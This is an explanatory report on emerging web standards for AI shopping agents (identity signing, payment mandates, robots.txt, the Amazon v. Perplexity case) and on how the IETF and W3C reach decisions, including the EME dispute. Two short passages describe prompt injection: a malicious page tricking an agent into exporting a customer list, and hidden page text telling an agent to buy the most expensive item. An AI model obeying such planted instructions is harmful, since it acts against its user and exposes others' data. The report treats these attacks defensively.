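The November meeting also included a session on audit records, called AUDIT. Kühlewind (2026) requested the session in May, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, because agents that act across many services make it hard to establish who is accountable. IETF leaders declined the request in July, but the session went ahead four months later. The agenda excluded presentations of solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion of what a group should cover.

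The W3C does most of its agent work in community groups, which anyone can join and whose reports are not W3C standards. The AI Agent Protocol group met during the W3C's annual conference in November 2025. The Semantic Agent Communication Community Group has a draft charter that covers identity, delegation, logs and the modelling of intent. Another group is drafting WebMCP, which would let a web page offer its functions directly to an agent in the visitor's browser.

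### Buying a pair of shoes

Suppose Ines asks her agent to buy black running shoes, EU size 39, for under 120 euros by Friday. A shop in her city has them, but its terms of use forbid bots.

**Her instruction.** Under version 0.1 of AP2, from September 2025, the agent would turn her request into an "intent mandate" with these fields:

```
natural_language_description:     "Black running shoes, EU size 39,
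                                   under 120 euros"
merchants:                        (empty)
requires_refundability:           false
user_cart_confirmation_required:  true
intent_expiry:                    "2026-12-11T18:00:00Z"
```

Ines has not named any shops, so the agent may use any suitable shop, including one that does not want the agent. Version 0.1 had no separate field for a price limit, so hers is inside a sentence that a payment company's software must interpret before it can check the limit. The confirmation field is "true" unless she changes it, so she must approve the basket before the agent pays.

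**Finding the shop.** The agent may use an ordinary search engine. If the shop had its own agent, it could describe that agent in an A2A card or, later, in DAWN's format. DAWN's charter lists type, reachability, communication protocol and services as examples of the minimum information, but not a shop's conditions for admitting visiting agents.

**Asking for the page.** A signed request under Web Bot Auth looks roughly like this, with capitals in place of the addresses and keys:

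```
GET /running/39
Host: SHOP
User-Agent: ExampleAgent/2.0
Signature-Agent: "AGENT-OPERATOR"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
   created=1796634000;expires=1796634300;
   keyid="KEY";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:SIGNATURE:
```

The signature expires after five minutes and covers the shop's address, so a thief who copies it cannot use it at another shop. The shop learns which operator's key signed the request, but not who Ines is, whether she is waiting at the screen, or whether the agent will read the page or buy something.

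An agent working inside Ines's own browser may send no signature and the same User-Agent line as any other browser. The HTTP standard encourages programs to name themselves and discourages them from using other products' names, but browser makers have used such names for decades, and Chrome's line still includes "Mozilla" and "Safari".

**The shop's answer.** The shop's terms are a page of ordinary prose. The shop can refuse a request by returning the HTTP code 403, "Forbidden", without giving a reason. The agent then cannot know whether the shop refuses all agents, refuses this operator, or objects to the speed of the requests, so it cannot tell Ines whether she could buy the shoes by hand.

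A shop may admit agents without meaning to. Shopify, which hosts online shops, has provided its shops with MCP servers since 2025. These offer bots a tool for filling a basket, even if the shop's terms, perhaps copied from a template, forbid bots. MCP has no dedicated field for a shop's terms, so the agent receives only the tool.

**Signing in.** If the agent uses Ines's own access token, the shop's records will show that Ines did everything. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), by the security consultancy Darinor, gives an example in which a malicious web page tricks an agent into exporting a customer list at 2 a.m., and the log shows a legitimate employee running a legitimate export. Since January 2020, OAuth has had a remedy, a token that names both the person and the agent acting for them, but naming the agent is optional. If Ines's agent passes the job to a second agent, the token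 can list both, but under the standard, the shop must ignore earlier agents when deciding on access.

After Ines approves the basket, AP2 produces a record that ties her approval to these shoes at this price. Another record shows the payment network that an agent took part and whether Ines was present. If the shoes arrive in the wrong size, the records help show whether she, the agent or the shop made the mistake. They do not determine who pays for the return, or whether the sale is valid even though the terms forbade the buyer's software.

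### Whether an agent must identify itself as one

Those who want to require agents to identify themselves can point out that shops bear the cost of fraud and returned goods, rely on telling people from programs to defend themselves, and cannot apply a rule about agents without recognising them. Honest operators benefit too, because a shop that cannot tell their agents from abusive ones will block both. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, thinks liability may be the most compelling reason. If an agent exceeds its budget or buys something its user ruled out, someone has to work out what authority it had.

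Opponents focus on the visitor's privacy. Ines could open the same page by hand without telling the shop what software she uses. Browsers do not tell websites whether a visitor uses a screen reader, partly because that would reveal a disability, and some people will use agents because they have a disability. Flanagan also describes someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. If several services can link that agent's requests, they can work out things that none of them needed to know.

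The two sides are partly arguing about different facts. A shop may need to know that a visitor is software acting for somebody, which company operates it, or which person sent it, and it can need one of these facts without the others. It needs Ines's name at the checkout, where it would ask any customer for a name and address. It needs only a stable key to limit traffic. Flanagan notes that a service can establish that an agent has authority to act without knowing who granted that authority.

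If millions of people use agents, the statement "this is an agent" alone reveals little about Ines. She objects to making it because the shop might turn her away, so this dispute depends on whether sites may refuse agents at all.

Krishnan (2026), in *Agent Communication Protocols*, describes an AI agent as autonomous and able to make decisions independently. A duty that used this definition might not cover a browser assistant that acts only when its user directs it.

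### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first major American case concerned that kind of assistant. The Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can sign in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the appeal court as saying that the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site.

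Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to send a User-Agent line that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Amazon also complained that Comet did not disclose when it was shopping for a real person.

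Amazon had a strong precedent. Jones Day (2026) summarises a 2016 case in which the same appeal court held that Facebook could bar Power Ventures from its systems even though Facebook's users had willingly shared their passwords with the company. On 9 March 2026 the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity, whatever its users had permitted. The appeal court paused the order before it took effect.

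Digital rights groups argued that Perplexity was the wrong defendant. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined, and ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) both supported the company. EFF argues that a violation of the law requires unauthorised "access", and that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

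The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction against Perplexity on 4 August because Perplexity probably did not "access" Amazon's computers in the legal sense, according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Judge Milan Smith added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest bid to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The ruling sent the case back to the district court, and no court has finally decided Amazon's claims.

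When Amazon lost its injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent, the court limited its ruling to the facts then before it and set no general principle on agents or on liability under other laws, as Retail Insight Network notes. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes further than the court did in concluding that retailers now face agents that no statute lets them bar. Lawyers who advise retailers treat the ruling as an early guidepost, in the words of Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026). The ruling does not oblige Amazon to serve agents, and Amazon may still try to detect and block them.

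The most important fact in the case for someone drafting a standard may be where the software ran. Comet reached Amazon from the user's own computer. An agent that runs in its operator's data centre and signs in from there looks more like Power Ventures, although Ines would notice no difference. The ruling also did not give agents a right to hide their identity. The court found that Perplexity was probably not the one visiting, so it did not need to decide whether Perplexity should have identified the Assistant.

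### Whether robots.txt binds an agent that a user sends

The robots.txt standard is addressed to "automatic clients known as crawlers". An agent that opens eight shopping sites to compare prices is automatic, but its purpose is not to collect pages across the web. Companies interpret the standard differently. Google tells site owners that its fetchers generally ignore robots.txt when a user has triggered the request, while Anthropic has told them that its user-triggered fetcher obeys the file.

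The best argument for having AI agents obey robots.txt is that most site owners know no other way to refuse access in a form that software reads. A company can describe almost any request as user-initiated, since a user's question lies somewhere behind it, but one question may cause dozens of fetches, and the publisher loses the user's visit however the request is described.

Site owners originally wrote their crawler rules with search engines in mind. Shopify's default robots.txt file has long barred crawlers from the /cart and /checkout pages, because those pages have no place in search results. An agent that obeyed this rule could not buy anything, even from a shop that welcomes agents. In July 2025 Shopify added a notice to the file barring agents from completing a payment without a final human review. The notice is in comment lines, which start with "#", so software that follows the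 standard skips it.

The Amazon case bears on this question only indirectly. Amazon had told Perplexity directly to stay away, which is a clearer refusal than a line in robots.txt, but the appeal court still saw no likely breach of the anti-hacking law. On the same facts, a robots.txt rule could hardly have helped Amazon more under that law, though it might matter in a contract dispute or in another country.

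### Whose instruction prevails

Ines, the shop and the agent's developer may each want something different, and the law may require something else. Some of these conflicts are easy to resolve. If the shop's terms rule out returns, EU law still gives Ines 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. If she tells the agent to stop asking for approval but the developer has built it to ask every time, she can choose another agent.

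The hard conflict is between Ines and the shop. Ines can cite the IAB's memo that the IETF should favour end users, and the old idea that a browser is the user's agent. The shop can answer that she accepted its terms when she opened an account, and that it pays for the servers. The IAB's conditions for intermediaries that alter web pages support both sides. They required only one party's consent, which Ines has given, but they were also meant to let the other party find out what was happening.

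Developers also have a claim to authority over the agent, because they may be liable for what it does and can see misuse across many users. But a developer can use that authority to steer purchases towards shops that pay it, so a rule that puts the developer above the user needs limits.

A hostile page could contain hidden text telling an agent to buy the most expensive pair. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, therefore gives instructions in web pages no authority by default. The shop's notice that bots must leave is also text on a web page, so the agent will treat it as information at most. If a standard gave such refusals their own field, agents could honour them without obeying whatever else a page contains.

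### How much to log

If Ines disputes the charge, a full log is the best evidence that she set a limit of 120 euros and that the agent ignored it. The log also protects the developer if the shop changed the price after she approved it. The draft architecture for AUDIT at the IETF includes agents' financial transactions and long unattended runs among its motivating cases.

When an AI agent buys shoes for Ines, a log explaining its choice may record that she has a foot injury, how much she could afford and which shops she rejected. The shop would like to have this information before it sets a price. Flanagan fears that records kept for traceability will let different services build a combined profile of one person.

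One section of the AUDIT draft covers "in-band" storage, which means carrying records inside the messages themselves. That makes a record harder to lose, but each company that handles a message could read the record unless the designers encrypt it. Alternatively, each party could log its own step and give the others only a hash of the log. In a dispute, Ines would disclose her log, and the shop could check it against the hash it had received. This protects her privacy better, but if her agent's developer has deleted the log, the shop has nothing to check against the hash.

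### Whether sites may refuse agents or charge them

A shop that earns money from advertisements and impulse purchases loses that income when an agent goes straight to the cheapest product. Its best argument for charging agents is that nobody has to serve every kind of customer at the same price, and that agents can send far more requests than people do. Charging agents would also be less restrictive than blocking them, because they could still use the site.

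Opponents worry about which agents a site would admit. Since 2025, Amazon has offered Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers. A large shop that sells through its own agent has a reason to turn away rival agents even if they cost it nothing. Fees could also keep some agents out, since a big AI company can pay them more easily than a volunteer who runs an agent at home.

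HTTP has reserved the code 402, "Payment Required", since the 1990s, and x402, a scheme that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase published in 2025, uses it to quote a price that software can pay. Web Bot Auth would make it easier to refuse particular callers by identifying them reliably. The Web Bot Auth group's *DRAFT Charter* warned against new "choke points" around the identity of non-browser programs and against barriers to new bots. It scheduled the technical specifications for April 2026 and a document on best practice for August. In October, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) still described the group as working on authentication.

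### What the designs have already decided

None of these documents announces a winner in the disputes above, but several of their required fields, optional fields and defaults favour one side:

| Design | Field or default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP | Programs should name themselves, but need not | An agent can pass for an ordinary browser |
| Web Bot Auth | A key identifies the operator, and no field covers the user or the purpose | Sites sort requests by company, and a person's own agent needs a published key |
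| OAuth token exchange | Naming the agent is optional | The user may appear to have done everything |
| A2A card | Skills are required, the company behind the agent is optional | A caller may not know whom to hold responsible |
| MCP, November 2025 | Software should assume that a tool can do damage unless its owner marks it otherwise | Caution is the default, which protects users |
| AP2, version 0.1 | An empty list of shops means any shop | The user's silence outweighs a shop's objection |

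The effects of these choices don't depend on why engineers made them, and most were probably made for ordinary reasons. For instance, making the agent name optional let companies adopt token exchange without changing their existing systems.

### Leaving the disputes open

The identity dispute is the easiest to leave unsettled, because a site can wait to ask for proof of identity until it needs it. Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a standard with a header that lets a server request a signature. Ines's agent could browse unsigned and sign at the checkout, which would add one exchange of messages. Shops could still demand a signature on the first page, so the standard would need to advise against that. Shops could ignore this advice, as they could any other part of the standard.

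To limit tracking, the agent could use a different identifier for Ines at each shop, as OpenID's sign-in standard already allows. Two shops that compared records would then not be able to tell that she was the same customer, unless she gave both the same address. Shops would also find it harder to spot someone who defrauds one shop after another, and payment companies, which see purchases at many shops, would have to do more of the fraud detection.

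For robots.txt, a drafter could copy Kelley's training token and define a separate token for agents sent by users. Existing crawler rules would then neither restrict nor permit these agents, and a shop could allow them into its catalogue but not its checkout. Until site owners learned about the token and set rules for it, agents would treat the lack of a rule as permission. The standard would also have to define a user-sent agent, for example as one that makes requests only while carrying out a task its user has just given it. An agent that watches for a price drop for three weeks would fall outside that definition, so the group would have to decide which rules apply to it.

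Refusals could include a reason from a short public list, such as "no agents", "no purchases by agents" or "too many requests". Ines would then learn that she can buy the shoes herself. Security teams may object that reasons help attackers adjust, so the list should also include an option to refuse without explanation.

A working group should be slower to write a rule on whether the user's or the site's instruction prevails. Requiring the agent to obey the most restrictive instruction is not neutral, because it gives every site a veto. The group can instead give each party's instruction its own field in the format, leave the outcome to law and contract, and require the agent to tell its user when it has gone ahead despite a site's stated refusal. Developers would have to build that notice, and some users would ignore it, but Ines would at least know that the shop might cancel her order.

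A few choices cannot stay open, because software has to do something. If Ines has not said whether she wants to approve the basket, the agent must either ask her or pay. AP2's designers chose to have it ask, which takes her a few seconds, whereas an unwanted purchase could mean a trip to the post office and a wait for the refund.

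## Reaching a decision when the group stays split

A working group that leaves a dispute open must still agree on the text of its protocol. Under the IETF's rule of rough consensus, the group can proceed without satisfying everyone, as long as it has answered every objection. The most detailed guide to the rule is RFC 7282, by Pete Resnick, then an engineer at Qualcomm.

### Answered or outvoted

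In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) advises chairs to look for unanswered objections instead of agreement. A chair who asks "Is everyone OK with choice A?" will hear from everyone with a mild preference for something else. A chair who asks "Can anyone not live with choice A?" will hear from the people who think it will fail, and can then ask for their reasons.

The group has answered an objection when it has understood the problem, weighed it and given a reason for going ahead anyway. The objector may still disagree, but the chair can declare rough consensus and should explain why. If a large majority just calls the objection invalid, it has outvoted the objector without reaching consensus. An objector who says "Forget it, do what you want" has given up without getting an answer. If two camps each drop an objection to get their own feature into the draft, both problems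 remain in it.

Suppose 100 people want to publish a protocol and five object that it will congest the network, because it has no way to slow down when traffic is heavy. If nobody replies to the five, the draft should stop, even if all 100 say during last call that it is ready.

In Resnick's opposite case, one expert wants to replace a well-known algorithm with a more elegant one that runs especially well on the expert's own hardware. The others reply that the existing algorithm is widely used, works acceptably on that hardware too and carries less risk. The draft can go ahead, even if the expert then recruits 100 colleagues who repeat the demand but have no new information when the chair asks for it.

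IETF chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against a proposal, which helps them decide where to start the discussion. If most people hum in favor, the chair can invite those opposed to explain why, and one of them may point out a flaw serious enough to reject the proposal. A show of hands would give the same information, but people tend to mistake it for a vote. The IETF avoids votes partly because it has no members, so nobody could say who is entitled to vote, and partly because counting rewards whoever recruits the most supporters.

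Some people at the IETF understood the rule differently. In 1999 Bradner judged the wiretapping question partly by whether opposition reached 80 percent, whereas Resnick denies that percentages can establish consensus. An IETF participant who reviewed a late draft objected in *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) that the draft changed existing practice while seeming to clarify it. In the final text, Resnick acknowledges a change from the older rule that the "dominant view" prevails.

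Resnick was writing about technical objections, and his test fits value disputes less well. Engineers can show whether a protocol congests a network. But if a writers' union objects that a draft lets companies train on books whose authors haven't stated a preference, nobody can show that the union is mistaken. The group can only explain why its charter, or a purpose both sides accept, supports the draft. Much more therefore depends on the chair's judgement of whether that explanation answers the objection.

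### Copy protection in the browser

The W3C faced its hardest test of this kind over digital rights management (DRM), software that stops people from copying films and other media. Browsers used to play protected video through plug-ins that users had to install separately. In February 2012, Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which lets a web page use a DRM system through the browser.

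When a viewer presses play, the page checks which DRM systems the browser supports. The DRM component, called a content decryption module, requests a key, and the page passes the request to the streaming service. If the viewer has paid, the service sends back the key in a form that only the module can use, and the module decrypts the video. EME standardises the exchange between the page and the module. It does not define the module, and in practice the companies that make the commercial ones keep their code secret.

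*'Lowering your standards'?* (Mason, 2019), a doctoral thesis on the case, recounts how the EME proposal got through its first stage. In February 2013 the chairs of the HTML working group judged that a call to publish it had failed. But they ruled that the subject was within the group's scope and asked participants to stop arguing from principle and raise only technical faults. In May they published a first draft, which the W3C allowed without consensus. By 2014 even Mozilla, which had opposed EME, was adding it to Firefox because its users would otherwise switch browsers to watch films.

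Security researchers objected because of the laws that protect DRM. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to circumvent DRM, in many cases even for otherwise lawful purposes, and other countries have similar laws. The maker of a decryption module could sue a researcher who examined it for flaws, so flaws in software on hundreds of millions of computers might go unreported.

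Accessibility groups were divided. Benetech, a non-profit that makes books accessible to people with disabilities, called DRM "the enemy of accessibility" in *Why We Are Voting Against the W3C Decision on Encrypted Media Extensions* (2017). Britain's Royal National Institute of Blind People and Media Access Australia also wanted legal protection for people who bypass DRM to adapt a video. When Doctorow, who represented EFF at the W3C, suggested that such groups spoke for all the members representing disabled people, another participant disagreed and named three accessibility consultancies.

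The W3C's own review, *EME and accessibility* (2017), found no barriers. Its tests showed that viewers could still get the captions and audio descriptions that a publisher supplies. Critics were more worried about captions and descriptions that publishers do not supply. A program that writes captions automatically needs the decrypted video, as Pacific Standard's *Are Internet Standards Standing in the Way of Digital Accessibility?* explains, and whoever extracts it risks prosecution. Tim Berners-Lee, the W3C's Director, acknowledged that DRM prevents independent developers from building players that add accessibility features.

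### The promise not to sue

EFF offered to drop its opposition if W3C members accepted a binding covenant limiting their use of DRM law. Members could still sue people for copyright infringement, but not for circumvention alone, so they could not sue a researcher who broke the encryption only to look for flaws. The W3C already had a similar arrangement for patents, under which companies that help write a standard agree not to use their patents to block others from implementing it.

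A W3C task force discussed the covenant for several months. The W3C reported that a large majority of members did not want to accept either it or a slightly different version that another member proposed. EFF objected in its appeal that the members had never properly decided, because the W3C had not put the question to them in a formal call for consensus. Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because the members' discussions were confidential. EFF also reported that Netflix had rejected even a promise covering only people who reveal flaws that harm users' privacy.

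In January 2017 Le Hégaret (2017), of the W3C's staff, told the working group that the Director had asked staff to find a solution acceptable to both sides and that there was still no consensus on protecting researchers. Berners-Lee approved EME on 6 July. The announcement, W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision*, grouped the objections under seven headings:

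| Objection | Director's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users lack protection from the modules | The requirements exist, though the specification cannot enforce them on closed software | Editors gathered them in one section |
| Free software cannot support EME fully | Anyone can implement EME itself, and browsers may leave it out | Addressed |
| EME does not define the modules | A later version could | Overruled for the first version |
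| There is no covenant | Members did not agree on one, and the group's charter never mentioned it | Overruled |
| People with disabilities cannot adapt videos | Tests found no barrier to captions or audio description | Editors clarified the text |
| New browsers will struggle to compete | Some newcomers had already added EME | Addressed |
| Archives cannot preserve encrypted films | The concern is right, but it is about DRM and copyright law | Overruled as out of scope |

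Berners-Lee met Resnick's test, which did not bind the W3C, on the objection about new browsers because he could point to newcomers that had done it, but the covenant's supporters were outvoted. He agreed with much of their concern and urged companies not to use the law against researchers, but he overruled them on the grounds that a minority should not block work the members had chartered. The W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which he co-chaired, had said in November 2015 that W3C policy should ensure that broad testing of the web's security remains possible. His decision did not explain how the W3C would meet that aim without a covenant.

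Participants sometimes disagreed about whether an objection had been answered. Harry Halpin, who had resigned from the W3C's staff over EME, complained that the group had ignored his proposal to switch it off by default. Singer (2017), of Apple, replied that the group had discussed the proposal extensively and that Halpin "just didn't get the result" he appeared to want.

### The appeal and the resignation

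EFF appealed the W3C's decision on EME. Mercier (2017), of the W3C, announced on 31 July that more than 5 percent of members had asked for a vote, enough to force one. According to W3C, 108 members supported the decision in September, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. Fewer than half of all members voted. Mason calls this the only official vote the W3C had ever held on a specification. About 65 percent of the members who took a side supported EME, well below the 80 percent that Bradner described as usual for rough consensus at the IETF.

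The W3C published EME as a Recommendation on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day. In its resignation letter, EFF accused the W3C of leaving browsers used by billions of people with "a legally unauditable attack-surface".

The best argument for the decision is that refusing EME would not have removed DRM from anyone's computer. Berners-Lee argued in W3C's *On EME in HTML5* (2017) that browser makers would have built it outside W3C, or film companies would have moved viewers to apps, which can collect far more about them. A browser can at least confine the DRM module and limit what it reports. The long dispute also improved the specification. In *Reflections on the EME debate*, W3C's chief executive credited critics with changes on security, privacy and accessibility.

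The best argument against it is that these benefits depend on somebody checking the modules, and the law discourages the people who would check. A rule that modules must not secretly send data home does little if a researcher who catches one doing so can be sued. EFF added that the W3C had given the project its staff, patent commitments and moral authority. If companies valued those, the W3C could have withheld them until researchers had protection.

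The main question is therefore how much bargaining power the W3C had. Berners-Lee thought it had little, partly because the companies likely to sue were not the same as those in the working group. The major browsers had shipped EME years before the vote, which supports him. But the companies spent five years arguing to get a Recommendation, so it must have been worth something to them. The W3C probably had more power when it first chartered the work. By the time EFF proposed the covenant, the members could reply that they had never agreed to one. A group that expects to need a legal promise from its members should write it into the charter.

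### From a Director to a Council

Berners-Lee settled the objections to EME personally, and critics asked why one person should have that power. In 2023 the W3C gave the job to a Council made up of its chief executive, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. Staff first try to settle a formal objection and write a report. If they fail, the Council either overrules the objection or upholds it and cancels the original decision. It publishes its reasons in both cases.

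W3C (2023) explains why it rejected alternatives to the Council. It doubted that it could find another Director whom everyone respected enough. It thought that staff might favour its funders, and that a vote of all members would turn every objection into a political campaign. Council members with an interest in a case do not have to step aside, though the others can vote to remove them. The W3C feared that a strict rule would exclude most of the people who understood the subject. It also reported that interested members had been deferential in trial Councils, but this is its assessment of its own design.

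Early Councils were slow and built up a backlog, but one found a compromise that the parties had missed. In a dispute over the group that maintains formats for subtitles, the Council suggested changes to the group's charter, the group adopted them, and Apple withdrew its objection (W3C, 2023). Mozilla thought the changes did not go far enough, and the Council overruled its objection.

By July 2026 the W3C listed ten completed cases under the permanent procedure:

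| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Council overruled the objection | 5 |
| Everyone adopted the staff's recommendation without a full Council | 3 |
| Council upheld the objection | 1 |
| Council handed the decision to the chief executive | 1 |

The successful objection opposed a plan to declare an interface for making phones vibrate obsolete. One success in ten could mean that most objections were weak or that the Council tends to defer to earlier decisions, and the count alone is not enough to tell which. The case handed to the chief executive concerned a group on privacy-preserving advertising. Rosewell (2022), of the company 51Degrees, filed a formal objection in October 2022, and the group did not start until November 2024.

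The W3C's June 2026 decision on digital driving licences is a good example of how to overrule an objection. The draft required browser makers to follow part of an international standard that they would have to buy. The objector argued that people cannot review or implement a standard they cannot read. The Council unanimously let the reference stand, reasoning that governments already issue licences in that format and that leaving it out would push developers towards less secure methods (W3C, 2026). But it agreed that the paywall was a problem, called the decision a narrow exception and listed what future groups must document before asking for another. An editor of the specification had given up his seat on the Council.

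The Council removes the dependence on one person, but the W3C's member organisations still elect most of its members, and most of those organisations are companies.

### Who takes part

Mason counted 423 members in December 2016. Of these, 292 were companies, 64 were academic or research organisations, 35 were non-profit or civil society groups, and 32 were government bodies. More than 70 percent came from North America or Europe.

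The EME mailing lists were open to the public and drew people from many sectors, but the discussion was not global. Of the 80 people who posted at least five messages, 73 were in North America or Europe, one was in Asia, one in South America and none in Africa. Four of the 80 were women, and they wrote 35 of the 3,024 messages. Much of the argument concerned an American law, so the regional figures may not hold for other groups. Mason also found that participants discussed users' rights much less on the lists than critics did elsewhere, as one would expect after the chairs had ruled out arguments from principle.

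The IETF charges no membership dues, but attending its meetings requires fees and travel, and following a group takes time. EDRLab, a European organisation that works on digital publishing, sent a participant to a 2026 AIPREF meeting in Toronto. About 30 people attended in person over two and a half days, and others joined remotely. The participant found that most were Americans with a background in the web, and that remote participation was hard for non-native English speakers. Discussion also ran in parallel by email, on the code-sharing site GitHub and in a meeting chat, so an alternative proposal could gather support in a thread that others had not yet read.

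These demands favour people whose employers pay them to attend, as critics of the W3C's advertising groups told Digiday. The same was true in the Do Not Track talks, where volunteers faced professional lobbyists. Employment can also restrict the people who attend, since a W3C representative votes for an organisation. EFF wrote that many members' representatives had privately called EME a terrible idea and wished their employers were on the other side. EFF named none of them, so this is weak evidence of how many there were.

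Governments can influence a standard without joining the group. In the driving-licence case, no government needed to argue for the paid standard, because their existing licences made it hard to leave out. Elected politicians have also complained that standards groups settle questions of public policy. In 2013 the Member of the European Parliament Amelia Andersdotter asked whether a private consortium should be settling copy protection while the European Commission was reconsidering copyright law.

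Human-rights reviews are one attempt to represent people who are absent from the discussions. Ten Oever and Cath (2017) proposed a list of questions for drafters in *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (RFC 8280), and Grover and ten Oever (2024) revised it in *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (RFC 9620). One question is whether a protocol makes it clear when somebody has restricted access, and why. A reviewer who asked this about the shop that rejects Ines's agent with only "Forbidden" would probably recommend that the shop also give a reason.

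There is little public evidence that such a review has changed a finished specification. Both documents come from the IETF's research counterpart and do not bind working groups, which can treat a review like any other comment. A group that edits its text after a review may also have had other reasons for the change. Grover and ten Oever expect reviews to have more effect early in drafting than at last call. The changes to EME are easier to trace, because the Director had to reply to the objections and told the editors what to clarify. A human-rights review would probably achieve more if the chairs had to publish a reply to each point before last call.

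### What a split group can still do

A group that is still divided after answering what it can may be able to **publish the part it agrees on**. This works if that part is useful alone and both sides would still want to finish the rest. AIPREF's chairs raised the idea after their failed last call, though Open Future had already objected that it would suit AI developers. Publishing early can cost one side its bargaining power, as EFF found when EME went ahead without the covenant. A chair can ask each side what would bring it back to the next meeting. If one side has no answer, publishing early will probably end the negotiation in that side's favour.

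If the split concerns a single passage that software cannot do without, the group can **publish the passage and mark the disagreement**. The W3C has a procedure for recording a "decision with dissent". In February 2026 Seltzer (2026), a chair of the group that drafts the driving-licence specification, used it to tell an objector that the group had chosen reasonably among trade-offs and that the objection would be noted when the document next changed stage. Such records are usually separate from the specification, where few readers will look. After Berners-Lee defended EME, one reader suggested putting a note about the controversy in the text itself. For AIPREF's open question about pasted links, a note might read:

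```
The group did not agree on whether a page that software
fetches from a link the user pasted counts as content the
user provided. This version treats it as provided. Those
who objected said that this lets anyone bypass a refusal.
```

A note recording the disagreement matters most when a law may refer to the standard, because a regulator who reads the note will know that the group did not agree on the definition. The note works poorly when the disputed passage is the central definition, since companies will implement the definition and ignore the note.

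A split group can include **two profiles** in one standard. Each profile is a named set of rules, and software declares which one it follows. For example, a standard for AI agents could have one profile that requires agents to sign every request and another that requires them to sign only at the checkout. This works well when each camp has companies ready to build its version and the two versions can communicate. However, if the receiver alone chooses the profile, it will choose the least burdensome one. Do Not Track was redesigned to work with several sets of compliance rules, but only after the advertisers had left the group, and few companies had a reason to adopt any of them.

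**A review date** makes sense if the two sides disagree about what will happen, such as whether shops will demand signatures from every agent. The group can publish the text, specify what it will measure and return to the question in two years. The Council suggested something similar for paywalled references, with a check at each later stage on whether the exception was still necessary. A date alone achieves little. By Mason's timeline, the W3C extended the charter of the EME group five times between December 2015 and May 2017. The group should also agree beforehand on what result would make it change or withdraw the text.

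Sometimes a group should close. The clearest signs are that objectors cannot name any change they would accept, that companies whose cooperation the standard needs have left, or that a legislature is about to decide the central question. The work can continue after the group closes. In the subtitle case, Mozilla asked the W3C either to change the group's charter or to replace the group with a community group, where people can keep drafting without the W3C's endorsement. A closing group can also publish its draft as a note, as the P3P group did, and include a list of the questions it could not settle and the arguments on each side. The next group, or a legislature, can then start from that list.
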